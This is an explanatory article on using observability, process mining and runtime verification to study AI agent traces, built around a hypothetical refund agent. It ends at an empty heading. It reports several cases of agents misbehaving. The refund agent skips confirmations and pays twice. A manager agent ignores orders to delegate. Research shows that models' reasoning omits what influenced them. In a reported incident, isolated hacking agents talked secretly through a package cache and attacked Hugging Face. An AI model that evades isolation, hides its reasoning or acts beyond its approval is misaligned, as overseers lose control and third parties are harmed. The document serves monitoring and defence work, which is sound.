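# Process mining, runtime verification and observability for AI agent behaviour

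## Agent traces and three ways of studying them

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by choosing and calling software tools. It looks up a record, reads the result, picks the next call, and continues until it finishes or gives up. Each step leaves a record, and three older disciplines offer methods for studying such records. Observability is the practice of recording what a running system does so that engineers can explain its behaviour afterwards. Process mining reconstructs the usual paths of a process from the records of many executions. Runtime verification checks an execution against rules written in a formal language. Each discipline relies on assumptions about the systems it was developed for. Human factors research, the study of how people work with machines, is also relevant when a person has to act on the results.

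### From a request to a trace

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it act, a developer writes descriptions of tools (ordinary functions such as "look up this order" or "refund this amount") and wraps the model in a program called the harness. The harness sends the model the user's request and the tool descriptions. If the model replies with a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names a tool and supplies its arguments, the harness runs the function, appends the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool or the harness reaches a limit on time or steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together. The same model may behave quite differently with another prompt or retry policy.

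One execution, from request to end, is a run. The ordered record of a run is its trace: the messages, the tool calls, their arguments and their results. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, treat this record as the whole of an agent's observable behaviour and leave the model's internal reasoning out of it. Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, have a more compact version, in which step number *i* of a run is a tuple

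*c*ᵢ = (*n*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ, *i*)

with *n*ᵢ the name of the tool, *a*ᵢ its arguments and *r*ᵢ the result, and the trace is the sequence of these tuples. That version has no place for chat messages, which matters if a customer's "yes, go ahead" arrives as a message and not as the result of a tool.

The terminology is not yet standard. Other authors call a trace a "trajectory" or "transcript", and Anthropic calls a run a "trial". Elkoussy and Perez use "harness" more narrowly, for a layer that monitors proposed calls and can block them, though "gate" is a better word for that.

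A trace is also different from the outcome of a run. In Anthropic's example, an agent may finish by telling a customer that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. A trace usually contains good evidence of the outcome because it includes the booking tool's reply. That evidence isn't conclusive, because a tool can return a success message for an action that later fails.

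### Why the same request leads to different calls

An agent given the same request twice may produce two different traces. A language model computes a probability for each possible next piece of text, and the software that runs it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A different draw early on can lead to a different first tool call, and the model reads the result of that call before making the next one, so small differences can grow. Developers can reduce the randomness by lowering a setting called temperature. At zero, the software always takes the most likely candidate, but *Agentic AI Process Observability* (Fournier, Limonad and David, 2025) cites work that found notable instability even at that setting. Traces can also differ for reasons outside the model, such as a database returning its records in a different order or a service timing out and causing a retry.

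For their own experiment, Fournier and colleagues built a calculator from three agents: one to break an expression into steps, one to do arithmetic with tools, and a manager to assign the work. They ran it 290 times on a single input, 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. In some runs the calculating agent called the tool for evaluating parentheses, although the input has none. They found from the logs that the model had added brackets around some sub-expressions. In most runs the manager did arithmetic itself, despite instructions to delegate and to call no tools. They propose fixing this with one line of configuration that explicitly gives the manager an empty list of tools.

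Fournier and colleagues draw a useful distinction between two sources of variation in an agent's behaviour. Some variation occurs because the developer's instructions contain a decision ("if the expression has parentheses, send it to the decomposer"), and some occurs because the instructions leave something open that the developer never noticed. A trace alone does not separate the two, so the researchers compare each branching point with the text of the instructions. Their study used a toy application on one open model, so it does not establish how much a current commercial agent varies.

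### A refund agent

A hypothetical agent that handles refunds for an online shop will serve as an example. Its numbers are also invented. The agent has five activities: look up the order (L), check the refund policy (P), get the customer's confirmation (C), issue the refund (R) and send an email (E). An engineer gives it a customer's request for a refund on one order and runs that request 100 times. Each run starts from a fresh copy of the shop's database, so the order always begins unrefunded.

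The shop has three rules:

1. A refund needs an earlier policy check and an earlier confirmation for that order, in either order.
2. An order gets at most one refund.
3. An email eventually follows every refund.

| Sequence of activities | Runs | Rule broken |
|---|---|---|
| L P C R E | 60 | none |
| L C P R E | 20 | none |
| L P R E | 12 | first |
| L L P C R E | 6 | none |
| L P C R R E | 2 | second |

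The agent refunds the customer without asking for confirmation in 12 runs, pays the refund twice in two others, and sends the email in every run. The remaining 86 runs follow all three rules.

The 100 runs form an event log of 496 rows, one per event. Each row has a case, an activity, and a position or time. The case identifies which events belong to the same sequence. In the refund log the case is the run, but an analyst could choose the order or the customer instead, and the choice affects the analysis. With the order as the case, the 100 test runs would become a single sequence containing 102 refunds. Fournier and colleagues grouped their calculator's events by agent instead of by run, which suited their interest in which agent called which tool.

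An activity is the label given to an event. The raw record might hold a function name, an order number and an amount, and "issue refund" is a description that somebody chose for it. A variant is a distinct sequence of activities, so the refund log has five variants. (Fournier and colleagues use "variant" in another sense, for versions of one process that have similar inputs and outcomes.)

Checking an agent's results without its sequence of calls can miss broken rules. All 100 runs end with a refund and an email, so a test that checks only for those two things passes every run, including the fourteen that break a rule. Anthropic's sketch of a test for a refund agent combines a check on the final state with a list of calls that the trace has to contain. Putting C on such a list would catch the twelve runs without a confirmation. The test would still miss the double refunds, because it doesn't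 count calls, and would miss a confirmation that came after the refund, because it doesn't check their order.

An engineer can just as easily make the opposite mistake and treat L P C R E, the most common path, as the only correct one. That would reject 40 runs, 26 of which break no rule. Those 26 swap two steps that the shop allows in either sequence, or look up the order twice.

### What goes in, what comes out, and on what assumption

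| | Observability | Process mining | Runtime verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | What did the system do in this run, and where did it fail or slow down? | Which paths do runs usually take? | Did this run keep this rule? |
| Input | Signals from instrumented code | An event log of many runs | A trace and a formal rule |
| Output | A linked, timed record of operations | A process model with frequencies | A verdict: kept, broken or undecided |
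| Main assumption | Every part that matters leaves a record | Events carry the right case and label, and the runs are representative | The rule is right, and the trace contains the events it mentions |
| Refund example | Arguments, results and times behind the 496 events | Five variants, the commonest with 60 runs | 12 runs break the first rule, 2 the second |

Distributed tracing, the part of observability that carries over most directly to agents, grew out of large web services. *Dapper, a Large-Scale Distributed Systems Tracing Infrastructure* (Sigelman, Barroso and colleagues, 2010) describes Google's tracing system, which has much in common with the earlier Pinpoint, Magpie and X-Trace. A single web search could involve thousands of machines, so an engineer who saw that searches were slow might not know which service was at fault, or even which services had taken part. Dapper tagged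 every record with an identifier for the original request and linked each timed operation, or span, to the operation that had started it.

Its builders wanted tracing everywhere and always on, partly because odd behaviour is often difficult or impossible to reproduce. This matters more for agents, since a second run of the same request may take another path. But it assumes that every tool is instrumented, which is demanding. If one tool isn't, its calls are missing from the record, and a reader may conclude that they never happened.

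The contents of each record matter as much. Dapper stored the name of each remote call but, for privacy and security, left out the data it carried unless a developer chose to add some. Recording a refund agent this way would still produce the sequence L P C R E, but it would not show whether the customer had confirmed the refund of the same order. Agent logs tend to hold more. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and found that agent logs commonly keep inputs, outputs and timings, while fewer keep the permissions under which the agent acted. A detailed log can therefore still lack a fact an investigator needs, such as whether the agent had authority to issue that refund.

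Process mining began as a way to avoid writing process models by hand. Many software development tools presupposed a formal model of how a team worked, but such models were difficult and expensive to produce. In *Automating Process Discovery through Event-Data Analysis*, Cook and Wolf (1995) proposed generating them from event data captured during the work. Agrawal, Gunopulos and Leymann (1998), in *Mining process models from workflow logs*, used the records of workflow systems, which route office tasks from one person or program to the next. The purpose of process mining has since widened. According to van der Aalst's *Process Mining*, organisations use it to uncover the processes they actually follow, diagnose problems and trigger corrections.

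The main assumption fails, for example, if an analyst tidies the refund log by merging consecutive repeats of an activity. The six runs with a double lookup then join the main path, which seems harmless, but so do the two runs with a double refund. The log now shows 68 runs of L P C R E and no longer records the double payments. A second limitation applies even when the data is good. Process mining can count the twelve runs without a confirmation, but the count doesn't establish that they are faults, because skipping that step would be the usual path if 88 runs had done it.

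Runtime verification starts from the rule. Its standard formalism, a language for statements about what happens before, after, always or eventually, goes back to Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977), which Elkoussy and Perez cite. Such statements can be used to prove, before a program runs, that it can never break them. Runtime verification is less ambitious. It uses a monitor, a program that reads events one by one, to check each execution as it happens or afterwards.

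*Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models are well suited to this approach. Their behaviour is random, their internal reasoning is opaque and their makers keep updating them, so proving their behaviour correct in advance is impractical, but their observable behaviour can still be checked. It is a vision paper and reports no experiments, but its argument needs little experimental support. A monitor for the second refund rule only has to count refunds per order, regardless of how the model decided to issue them.

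It does need the trace to contain the right events. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules that have the same form as the first refund rule: a risky action requires an earlier approval. They applied them to recorded runs from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, and found that the recordings contain no approvals at all. The approval condition could never hold, so the rules only detected risky kinds of action, and a list of keywords would have reached the same verdicts. The same happens with the refund log if every C is deleted from the recording. All 100 runs then break the first rule, even though 88 of the customers did confirm.

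### Where the three already overlapped

Researchers combined process mining with temporal logic well before there were language-model agents to study. The clearest example is DECLARE, a process language that Maja Pesic and colleagues introduced in 2007. A DECLARE model is a list of constraints and allows any behaviour that satisfies them, whereas an ordinary process model is a kind of flowchart that allows only the paths it shows. Elkoussy and Perez describe DECLARE as based on temporal logic over finite traces, and they modelled their own rule language directly on it.

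The refund rules closely match its basic constraints. The first rule is a pair of "precedence" constraints (no refund before a policy check, none before a confirmation), the second limits how often an activity may occur, and the third is a "response" constraint. The phrase "for that order" goes beyond these, because it requires the monitor to compare data as well as labels.

The word "finite" also matters. Temporal logic originally described programs that run indefinitely, where the statement "an email will eventually follow" never becomes false because the email could always come later. But an agent's run ends, and by then the email has either been sent or not, so the third rule has a definite answer.

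Automata are a second link between the fields. An automaton is a machine with a finite set of states that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. Any rule in temporal logic over finite traces has an equivalent automaton. For the first refund rule, ignoring order numbers, the automaton needs four states to track which steps have happened (neither, only the policy check, only the confirmation, or both) and a fifth for "broken". The directly-follows graph, the most familiar diagram in process mining, has an arrow from one activity to another wherever the second came immediately after the first in some run. It can also be read as an automaton whose state is the latest activity. Some of the earliest process discovery methods produced finite-state machines directly.

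Reading the graph and the five-state machine as automata makes them comparable and shows what the graph leaves out. In the refund log, 32 runs follow the arrow from P to R. Twenty of them obtained the confirmation before the policy check, which satisfies the first rule, and the other twelve never obtained it. The graph tracks only the latest activity, so it cannot distinguish the two groups as the five-state machine can. Finding the runs that break the rule therefore requires going back to the individual sequences.

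The third overlap is the task of checking a recorded run, which process miners call conformance checking when they compare the run with a process model and people in runtime verification call offline monitoring when they compare it with a rule. Cook and Wolf (1997) were already measuring discrepancies between models of software processes and their executions, reasoning that when the two diverge "something significant is happening".

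Conformance checking usually produces a degree, such as how much of the run the model can reproduce, while runtime verification usually produces a verdict. Their specifications also differ. The run L L P C R E deviates from a flowchart that contains only L P C R E, but it satisfies the three refund rules. Both results are correct, but an engineer who sends every deviation from the flowchart to a human reviewer will send many harmless ones.

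The fields have overlapped for years. In *AUTOBIZ*, De Giacomo, Dumas and colleagues' report of a 2025 seminar on autonomous business processes, Marco Montali describes a long-standing programme that uses the same finite-trace logics and automata to analyse deviations in past logs and to detect them while a process is running. Elkoussy and Perez now do something similar for agents. They give each constraint a weight and score a finished trace by the share of the total weight that it satisfies, which yields a degree, as in conformance checking. The same constraints can also block a tool call before it executes, if the beginning of a run is enough to decide them. This works for the second of the refund rules, which a second refund breaks immediately, but not for the third, because the email could still come later.

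Observability joined the other two later, mostly as a source of data. *Semantic Feature Analysis* (2026), for example, describes a pipeline that takes agent traces from a store based on OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording spans. The pipeline treats the traces as a process event log and mines from them a graph of actions and the transitions between them. It groups model calls that share a system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives the model) and counts each group as one action. This works only if the recording identifies each call's system prompt.

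## Recording what an agent does

OpenTelemetry records a run as a tree of spans. The refund agent's most common run, L P C R E, might produce this tree (the timings are invented):

```
invoke_agent refund_agent           48.0 s
├─ chat                              1.2 s
├─ execute_tool look_up_order        0.2 s
├─ chat                              0.9 s
├─ execute_tool check_policy         0.1 s
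├─ chat                              1.0 s
├─ execute_tool ask_customer        41.0 s
├─ chat                              1.1 s
├─ execute_tool issue_refund         0.6 s
├─ chat                              0.8 s
├─ execute_tool send_email           0.1 s
└─ chat                              1.0 s
```

The top span covers the whole run. The spans below it record six calls to the model, which OpenTelemetry labels "chat", and five calls to tools. Every span has a start time, an end time, its own identifier and its parent's identifier. An engineer who wonders why a refund took 48 seconds can see that the agent spent 41 of them waiting for the customer. If the model always calls tools one at a time, the 100 refund runs produce 1,192 spans, of which 496 are the tool calls in the event log.

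Spans also carry named fields. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines those of the top span, and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers the model and tool calls. The main ones, as of spring 2026, were these (tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes):

| Span | Standard fields | Opt-in fields |
|---|---|---|
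| Agent invocation | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; model; token counts | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Model call | Provider; model requested and model that answered; temperature; token counts; reason the model stopped | System instructions, messages, tool definitions |
| Tool call | Tool name and description; call identifier; type of error, if any | Arguments, result |

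An opt-in field stays empty unless a developer turns it on. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, inputs and outputs by default because they are sensitive and often large. A default recording of the run above therefore has a 41-second span for the question to the customer but doesn't include the answer, so it would look the same if the customer had typed "no".

In this tree, the agent asks its question through a tool. A harness could instead put the question in an ordinary chat message, and then the confirmation would have no tool span. The agent's message would end one invocation and the customer's reply would start another, linked by the conversation identifier. The reply would appear only in the next model call's message history, an opt-in field.

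### A standard that is still changing

OpenTelemetry's "semantic conventions" are agreed names and meanings. In spring 2026, the conventions for generative AI had spans for creating an agent, invoking an agent, executing a tool, calling a model, creating embeddings (numerical representations of text) and retrieving documents. All of these spans had the status "Development", so their names could still change. The only stable fields in the agent, model and tool spans were the error type and the server's address and port.

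The conventions have since moved to a separate repository. The project's old page now holds only a notice, OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, which directs readers there. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, an article for the gateway vendor TrueFoundry, dates the move to June 2026. The new repository had no official release by 21 August, and its conventions still had Development status. They now include operations for planning, invoking a workflow, and reading and writing an agent's memory.

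Name changes matter to anyone who counts events. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists changes to OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, and release 1.41 split the agent invocation span into one kind for remote agents and another for agents inside the same program. Names also differ between vendors. Sentry, which sells monitoring software, labels a model call "request" in its guide *AI agent observability*, while OpenTelemetry uses "chat".

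*Day 29｜展望* (Fngi, 2026) points out that a dashboard that filters on an old name may silently lose part of its data after a software update. Suppose an update halfway through the 100 refund runs renames the refund tool's span. A query for the old name would find refunds only in the early runs, without reporting an error. An engineer would suspect the recording at once if this were ordinary software, but an agent's behaviour varies anyway, so the gap could be mistaken for a change in behaviour. Fngi advises translating all names into one version when exporting the data, and checking regularly that the dashboard still covers everything it should.

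Even with agreed names, somebody has to find the right places in each agent framework, write code that emits spans there and maintain it as the framework changes. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) reports that this takes substantial engineering time for every new framework. The project has been testing whether a team of agents can do much of the work while engineers review the plan and the code.

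### What ordinary telemetry misses

A web server returns status code 200 when it has handled a request without an error. Sentry's guide describes a request that returned 200 after 4.2 seconds even though the answer was wrong. The agent made five model calls, and in the third it picked the wrong tool, which returned outdated information that the model then summarised accurately. No component failed in a way the server could detect. The fourteen refund runs that break a rule would also return 200, and each double refund would appear as two successful tool calls.

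A recorded error also doesn't prove that the action failed. If the first refund call in a run times out, its span has the error type "timeout", but the payment may have gone through before the reply was lost. A second refund call then either replaces a failed payment or pays the customer twice. The shop's payment records can show whether the first payment went through, which the spans don't record.

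Some faults start long before they become visible. Suppose the refund agent keeps notes between runs, and in March it saved a customer's email address. The customer changes the address in June. In July the agent reads the old note at the start of a run and later sends the refund email to an address that nobody checks. Every span in the July run succeeds, and the run satisfies the rule that an email follows every refund. The cause lies in the March run, but the tree doesn't lead there because it links each operation to whatever started it, not to the source of its information. To find the cause, an engineer would need a record of the memory read that identifies the note and the date the agent wrote it. The newer OpenTelemetry conventions cover memory operations, though Wang points out that agent spans appear only if the framework or its instrumentation emits them.

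Shell commands leave a larger gap. Coding agents commonly have a tool that runs any command on a computer, and a single tool span covers everything the command does. If the refund agent ran a script that looked up an order, refunded it and emailed the customer, the record would contain one event instead of three. Recording the arguments would reveal the script's name but not its contents, which somebody may have edited since. Programs that the script starts produce spans only if they have their own instrumentation, and those spans join the tree only if the programs also receive the trace's identifier.

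A gateway can record programs that nobody instrumented. It is a server that forwards traffic to models and tools and logs it. Snowflake's *Full-Stack Agent Tracing with Cortex AI Gateway* presents the company's own product as a replacement for instrumenting every client by hand, and even a one-off script gets a span if its traffic goes through the gateway. The gateway cannot log a tool that runs inside the harness, or a script that calls the payment service directly with its own password.

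Checking that a log is complete requires a second source, because missing events can't be found from the log alone. In the refund example, the event log contains 102 refunds, so the payment records in the 100 test databases should also contain 102. If the log has fewer than the payment records, the agent issued some refunds through a route without instrumentation. This comparison works for payments because another system records them independently. It is much harder for actions such as reading a file, which usually leave no second record.

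### Reasoning text as evidence

Many current models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool, but ordinary telemetry captures little of it. Release 1.41 of the OpenTelemetry conventions added a field for the number of reasoning tokens, according to Greptime, but an engineer can't learn the content of the reasoning from a token count. A harness can store the text itself if the model's developer makes it available.

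Suppose that in one of the twelve runs without a confirmation, the agent's reasoning before the refund reads "the customer has already agreed". This gives the engineer something to look for, such as an earlier message that the agent misread, but only a message from the customer could show that the customer agreed. The reasoning is more useful as a lead than as an explanation of the refund, because a model's written reasons can omit what influenced its choice.

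Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and checked how often a model that used the hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are old, so the percentages may not carry over to current ones, but they are low enough that an engineer shouldn't clear an agent just because its reasoning contains nothing suspicious. Reasoning that openly plans to skip the confirmation, however, does justify a closer look at the run.

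### Approvals missing from recorded runs

Kekatos and colleagues examined three public collections of agent runs to see whether the recordings would support rules about earlier events. AgentDojo's recordings contain no approvals. STAC consists of 483 attacks, each a chain of individually harmless calls that ends in a harmful one. R-Judge has 571 records labelled safe or unsafe.

| Share of runs or records that contain it | AgentDojo | STAC | R-Judge |
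|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% (0 of 6,899) | 1.2% (6 of 483) | 0.4% (2 of 571) |
| Recipient or payee | 38.8% | 58.4% | 5.8% |
| Object acted on | 36.4% | 34.2% | 47.3% |
| Real timestamps | none | none | none |
| State before and after a call | none | none | none |

The recordings include the order of the calls but no clock times, so a rule such as "the customer's confirmation must be less than a day old" can't be checked on any of them.

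For AgentDojo, a better record would not bring the approvals back. Each of its 6,899 runs has exactly one user message, which states the task at the start, and the agent then works alone until it finishes. An approval is an answer to a proposed action, so it needs a user message after the proposal, and AgentDojo's protocol has no room for one. None of its 68 tools asks for approval either. A developer could add an approval field to the format and it would stay empty in every run. (The audit separately counts "user confirmation" in 4.6% of AgentDojo runs, but with one user message per run these can't be answers to anything the agent proposed.)

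STAC runs have 2.61 user messages on average, so Kekatos and colleagues searched those messages for words of approval instead of relying on tool names. The number of chains with a detected approval rose from 6 to 70 with a loose search and to 39 with a strict one. An approval must come before the harmful step to authorise it, and only three chains had one there.

They then ran the same search on τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves airline and shop customers under a written policy. The policy requires the agent to get the user's confirmation before changing anything. In 1,039 of the 1,980 recorded runs (52.5%), the user gives permission before the tool call that makes the change, and each permission follows an agent message that contains no tool call. Recordings of agents can therefore contain approvals if a user is present to give them.

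The 52.5% doesn't measure how often the agents followed the policy. About 11% of the runs change nothing and need no permission. Among the rest, the share is about 59%, and the search found no permission in the remaining 700 or so runs. In some of these the agent may not have asked, and in others the user may have agreed in words that the search didn't cover. The search also can't determine whether the change a user agreed to was the one the agent then made.

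τ-bench's 26 tools don't include an approval tool either, so all 1,039 permissions are in chat messages. A recording with OpenTelemetry's default settings would lose them all, which would have the same effect as deleting every C from the refund log.

### Twelve fields for checking rules

Kekatos and colleagues propose a minimum of twelve fields for every recorded event. The table matches these fields to the three refund rules, which cover confirmation, repeat refunds and emails.

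| Field | What it would hold | Rule that uses it |
|---|---|---|
| `timestamp` | Clock time | Confirmation and email rules, to order events from different machines |
| `actor` | Who acted | Confirmation rule: the customer has to confirm, not the agent |
| `tool` | Name of the function | All three, as the raw material for `action` |
| `action` | Kind of step, such as "refund" | All three |
| `object` | Order number | All three |
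| `recipient` | Who receives the money or email | Email rule, if the email has to reach the customer |
| `source` | Where a value came from | Confirmation rule, if the order number came from someone else's text |
| `approval_id` | The approval that covers this call | Confirmation rule |
| `session_id` | The run or conversation | One-refund rule, to keep the 100 test runs on one order apart |
| `state_before`, `state_after` | Whether the order stood refunded | One-refund rule, to tell a failed attempt from a payment |
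| `trust_domain` | How far to trust the origin | Confirmation rule, to exclude a planted "yes" |

If every event arrives in the right order and every tool works, the three rules can be checked with just four of the twelve fields: action, order number, actor and session. The other fields matter when something goes wrong, such as a timeout, a forged confirmation or an email to the wrong person. A rule with a deadline, such as one requiring an email within an hour of the refund, also needs clock times.

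OpenTelemetry records times, tool names and, where available, a conversation identifier, but it omits arguments and messages unless a developer turns them on. The benchmark recordings include arguments and messages but no times. Neither has a standard place for approvals, the state before and after a call, or trust. A developer can add custom fields to a span, but other people's tools won't be able to interpret them.

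When the harness calls a tool, it already has the time and the tool's name, but other fields take more work to record. Kekatos and colleagues consider all the fields easy to record because, they say, the harness has every one of them at that moment. However, `state_after` doesn't exist until the call has finished, and reading the state before and after a refund takes two extra queries to the shop's database. For `trust_domain`, somebody first has to decide which sources deserve trust. The approval field depends on the design of the conversation, as AgentDojo shows.

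### The cost of recording more

Fuller recording takes a lot of space. A harness typically sends the whole conversation to the model at each step, so recording the input of every model call stores the same messages repeatedly. In the run L P C R E, the six model calls receive 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 messages, which makes 36 stored messages for a conversation of 12. In general, a run with *n* tool calls, made one at a time, has 2*n* + 2 messages, and its recorded inputs contain (*n* + 1)² messages, counting repeats. With 100 tool calls, that is 10,201 stored messages for a conversation of 202.

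OpenTelemetry describes three options for developers, who can record no content, record it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. It considers recording on the spans best suited to settings such as testing, where the volume is manageable and the storage complies with any privacy rules that apply. For live systems with large volumes or sensitive data, it recommends separate storage, which can have stricter access controls than the spans. An engineer looking into slow refunds can then read the timings without reading customers' messages.

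Checking the refund rules requires the order number, a record of the confirmation and its link to the refund, but not the customer's full message. As a compromise, a developer could put those few values on the span and keep the message in restricted storage for a limited time. However, the developer has to know in advance which values will matter. An investigator who later wants to know whether the customer understood the question will need the full message.

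Sampling, or keeping only some of the runs, reduces both storage and the amount of personal data. It has little effect on estimates of average response times, but it easily misses rare faults. An engineer who keeps ten of the 100 refund runs at random has a 74% chance of keeping at least one run without a confirmation and only a 19% chance of keeping at least one double refund. Choosing at the start of a run doesn't improve those odds, because the fields that OpenTelemetry recommends supplying at that point, such as the operation, provider and model, are the same for a correct refund and a double one. A system can instead hold all the spans of a run until it ends and then decide whether to keep them, for example by keeping every run with two refunds. This requires temporary storage for all spans, and the engineer has to know which pattern to look for.

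Dropping individual spans from a run is worse than dropping the whole run, because the confirmation rule raises a false alert if the confirmation's span is missing.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Logging is also a legal duty for some systems. Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may pose a risk or undergo a substantial modification, helping the provider monitor the system after release, and helping the organisation that uses it monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and users to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

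Article 12 specifies what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems must decide which events are relevant. The Article doesn't mention approvals or the state before and after an action, although an agent's provider would find it hard to identify risky situations without some of this information.

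These duties don't apply yet, because an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the obligations for high-risk systems (*The National Law Review*, "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force", July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An online shop's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer can choose what to log, within the limits of data protection law.

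## Turning recordings into an event log

A tree of spans describes one run. To compare many runs, an engineer has to turn the spans into an event log. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (2025) gives the usual definition of an event as a tuple

*e* = (*c*, *a*, *t*, *d*₁, …, *d*ₘ)

where *c* is the case, *a* the activity, *t* the time and each *d* a further attribute, such as an amount. Spans come with times, but somebody has to choose what counts as a case and how to name the activities, and a later analysis can't find a difference that these choices have removed.

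### From spans to rows

The refund run L P C R E has twelve spans, which become five rows:

| Tool in the span | Case | Activity | Start | End | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `look_up_order` | run 17 | look up order | 1.2 s | 1.4 s | 1042 |
| `check_policy` | run 17 | check policy | 2.3 s | 2.4 s | 1042 |
| `ask_customer` | run 17 | get confirmation | 3.4 s | 44.4 s | 1042 |
| `issue_refund` | run 17 | issue refund | 45.5 s | 46.1 s | 1042 |
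| `send_email` | run 17 | send email | 46.9 s | 47.0 s | 1042 |

The conversion drops the top span and the six model calls because none of the refund rules involve them, though an engineer studying the model's response times would want to keep them. The order number comes from the tools' arguments, which are recorded only if that option is turned on.

The third row takes the most judgement. The activity mapping has to use the tool's result, because a "no" from the customer needs a different label. The timestamp is also hard to choose, because the agent asked at 3.4 seconds and the customer agreed at 44.4. A log that keeps only start times would put the agreement 41 seconds too early. That does no harm here because nothing else happened in between, but if the agent had issued the refund while waiting, the log would wrongly show the agreement first.

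### Choosing the case

Each of the 100 test runs started from a fresh database, but a live shop's database doesn't reset. Suppose a customer asks for a refund on order 1042 on Monday, and the agent pays it in run A. On Thursday the customer writes again to ask where the money is, and the agent pays it a second time in run B. Both runs follow the path L P C R E.

If each run is a case, the log contains two cases with one refund each, and both satisfy the rule that an order gets at most one refund. If each order is a case, the same rows form the single sequence L P C R E L P C R E, and the second R breaks the rule. A check that examines one case at a time finds the double refund only when both refunds are in the same case.

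| Case | Useful for | Weakness in the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Run | Time per task, retries, wasted steps | Misses a second refund in a later run |
| Session | Confirmations that arrive in a separate message | Misses a second refund in a new conversation |
| Agent | One agent's workload | Mixes events from unrelated orders |
| Order | All three refund rules | Splits up a run that handles several orders |

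An analyst can study individual agents without making the agent the case. For their calculator, Fournier and colleagues used the run number as the case and joined the agent's name to the tool's name to form the activity. Multiplication by the manager and multiplication by the calculating agent therefore became different activities in the same sequence. If they had labelled activities by tool alone, the log would not have shown that the manager tended to do its own arithmetic.

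### Events that belong to several objects

Even a well-chosen case causes problems when one event concerns several things. Suppose a customer returns two orders and the agent sends one email about both refunds. If each order is a case, the email has to go into both sequences, because otherwise one of them would break the rule that an email follows every refund. The log then contains two emails although the customer received one. Process miners call this duplication convergence. If each customer is a case, unrelated events can mix in one sequence, which is called divergence. For example, a confirmation for order 1043 may come just before a refund of order 1042 and appear to authorise it. *A Framework for Object-Centric Predictive Monitoring of Collaborative Processes* (2026) describes both as distortions caused by forcing each event into exactly one case.

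An object-centric event log avoids this by letting an event refer to any number of objects. In the definition from *An ER-Model-Based Framework for Case Notion Selection in Object-Centric Processes* (2026), each event has an identifier, an activity, a time, a set of objects and other attributes, and every object has a type. One event in its example log concerns two orders, one package and two items. An ordinary log would contain that event twice if each case were an order, but only once if each case were a package.

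Here are five events from the refund agent in this form:

| Event | Activity | Run | Orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | issue refund | A | 1042 |
| 2 | issue refund | B | 1042 |
| 3 | issue refund | D | 1043 |
| 4 | issue refund | D | 1044 |
| 5 | send email | D | 1043, 1044 |

Counting refunds by run would flag run D, which correctly refunded two different orders, and would miss the double refund of order 1042. Counting by order avoids both errors. An analyst can also extract an ordinary log from this table later, using the run as the case for one question and the order for another.

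This flexibility depends on somebody identifying the objects in every event. Identifying them is easy for a refund call whose arguments include an order number, but much harder for a chat message such as "yes, both please". *ExOAR* (2025), which extracts object-centric logs from text such as support tickets, lists ambiguous references and implicit relationships among the difficulties.

### Messages between isolated agents

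Agents in separate runs can interact, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, and meant to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. The agents all installed software from the same package repository, and they left messages by creating directories in its cache. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

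METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, had about 1,300 transcripts, each from a single agent's run, and a copy of the message board. It relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that wrote and read them. With the roughly 285 transcripts it had at first, it could identify the writer of only three of 15 sampled messages about the attack. OpenAI later supplied a much fuller set.

METR doesn't discuss event logs, but its account suggests that a log that treats each run as a case would obscure this kind of coordination. Writing a message would be an event in one case and reading it an event in another, so a method that analyses each case separately couldn't connect them. This is an inference from how such logs work, and nobody appears to have tested it on the data. An object-centric log could treat each message as an object and link its writer to its readers, but somebody would first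 have to realise that the directories were messages. Wang and colleagues found logging approaches that record messages and delegation between agents, though developers would normally set these up for the channels that agents are supposed to use.

In the same data, even the number of events depends on what counts as one event. The 70,000 messages and files took up about 1.2 million entries on the board because the agents split each file into hundreds or thousands of fragments. A log with one row per entry would consist mostly of pieces of files. METR put the fragments back together and counted about 6,000 files and 63,000 other messages, but left some entries unclassified.

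### Naming the activities

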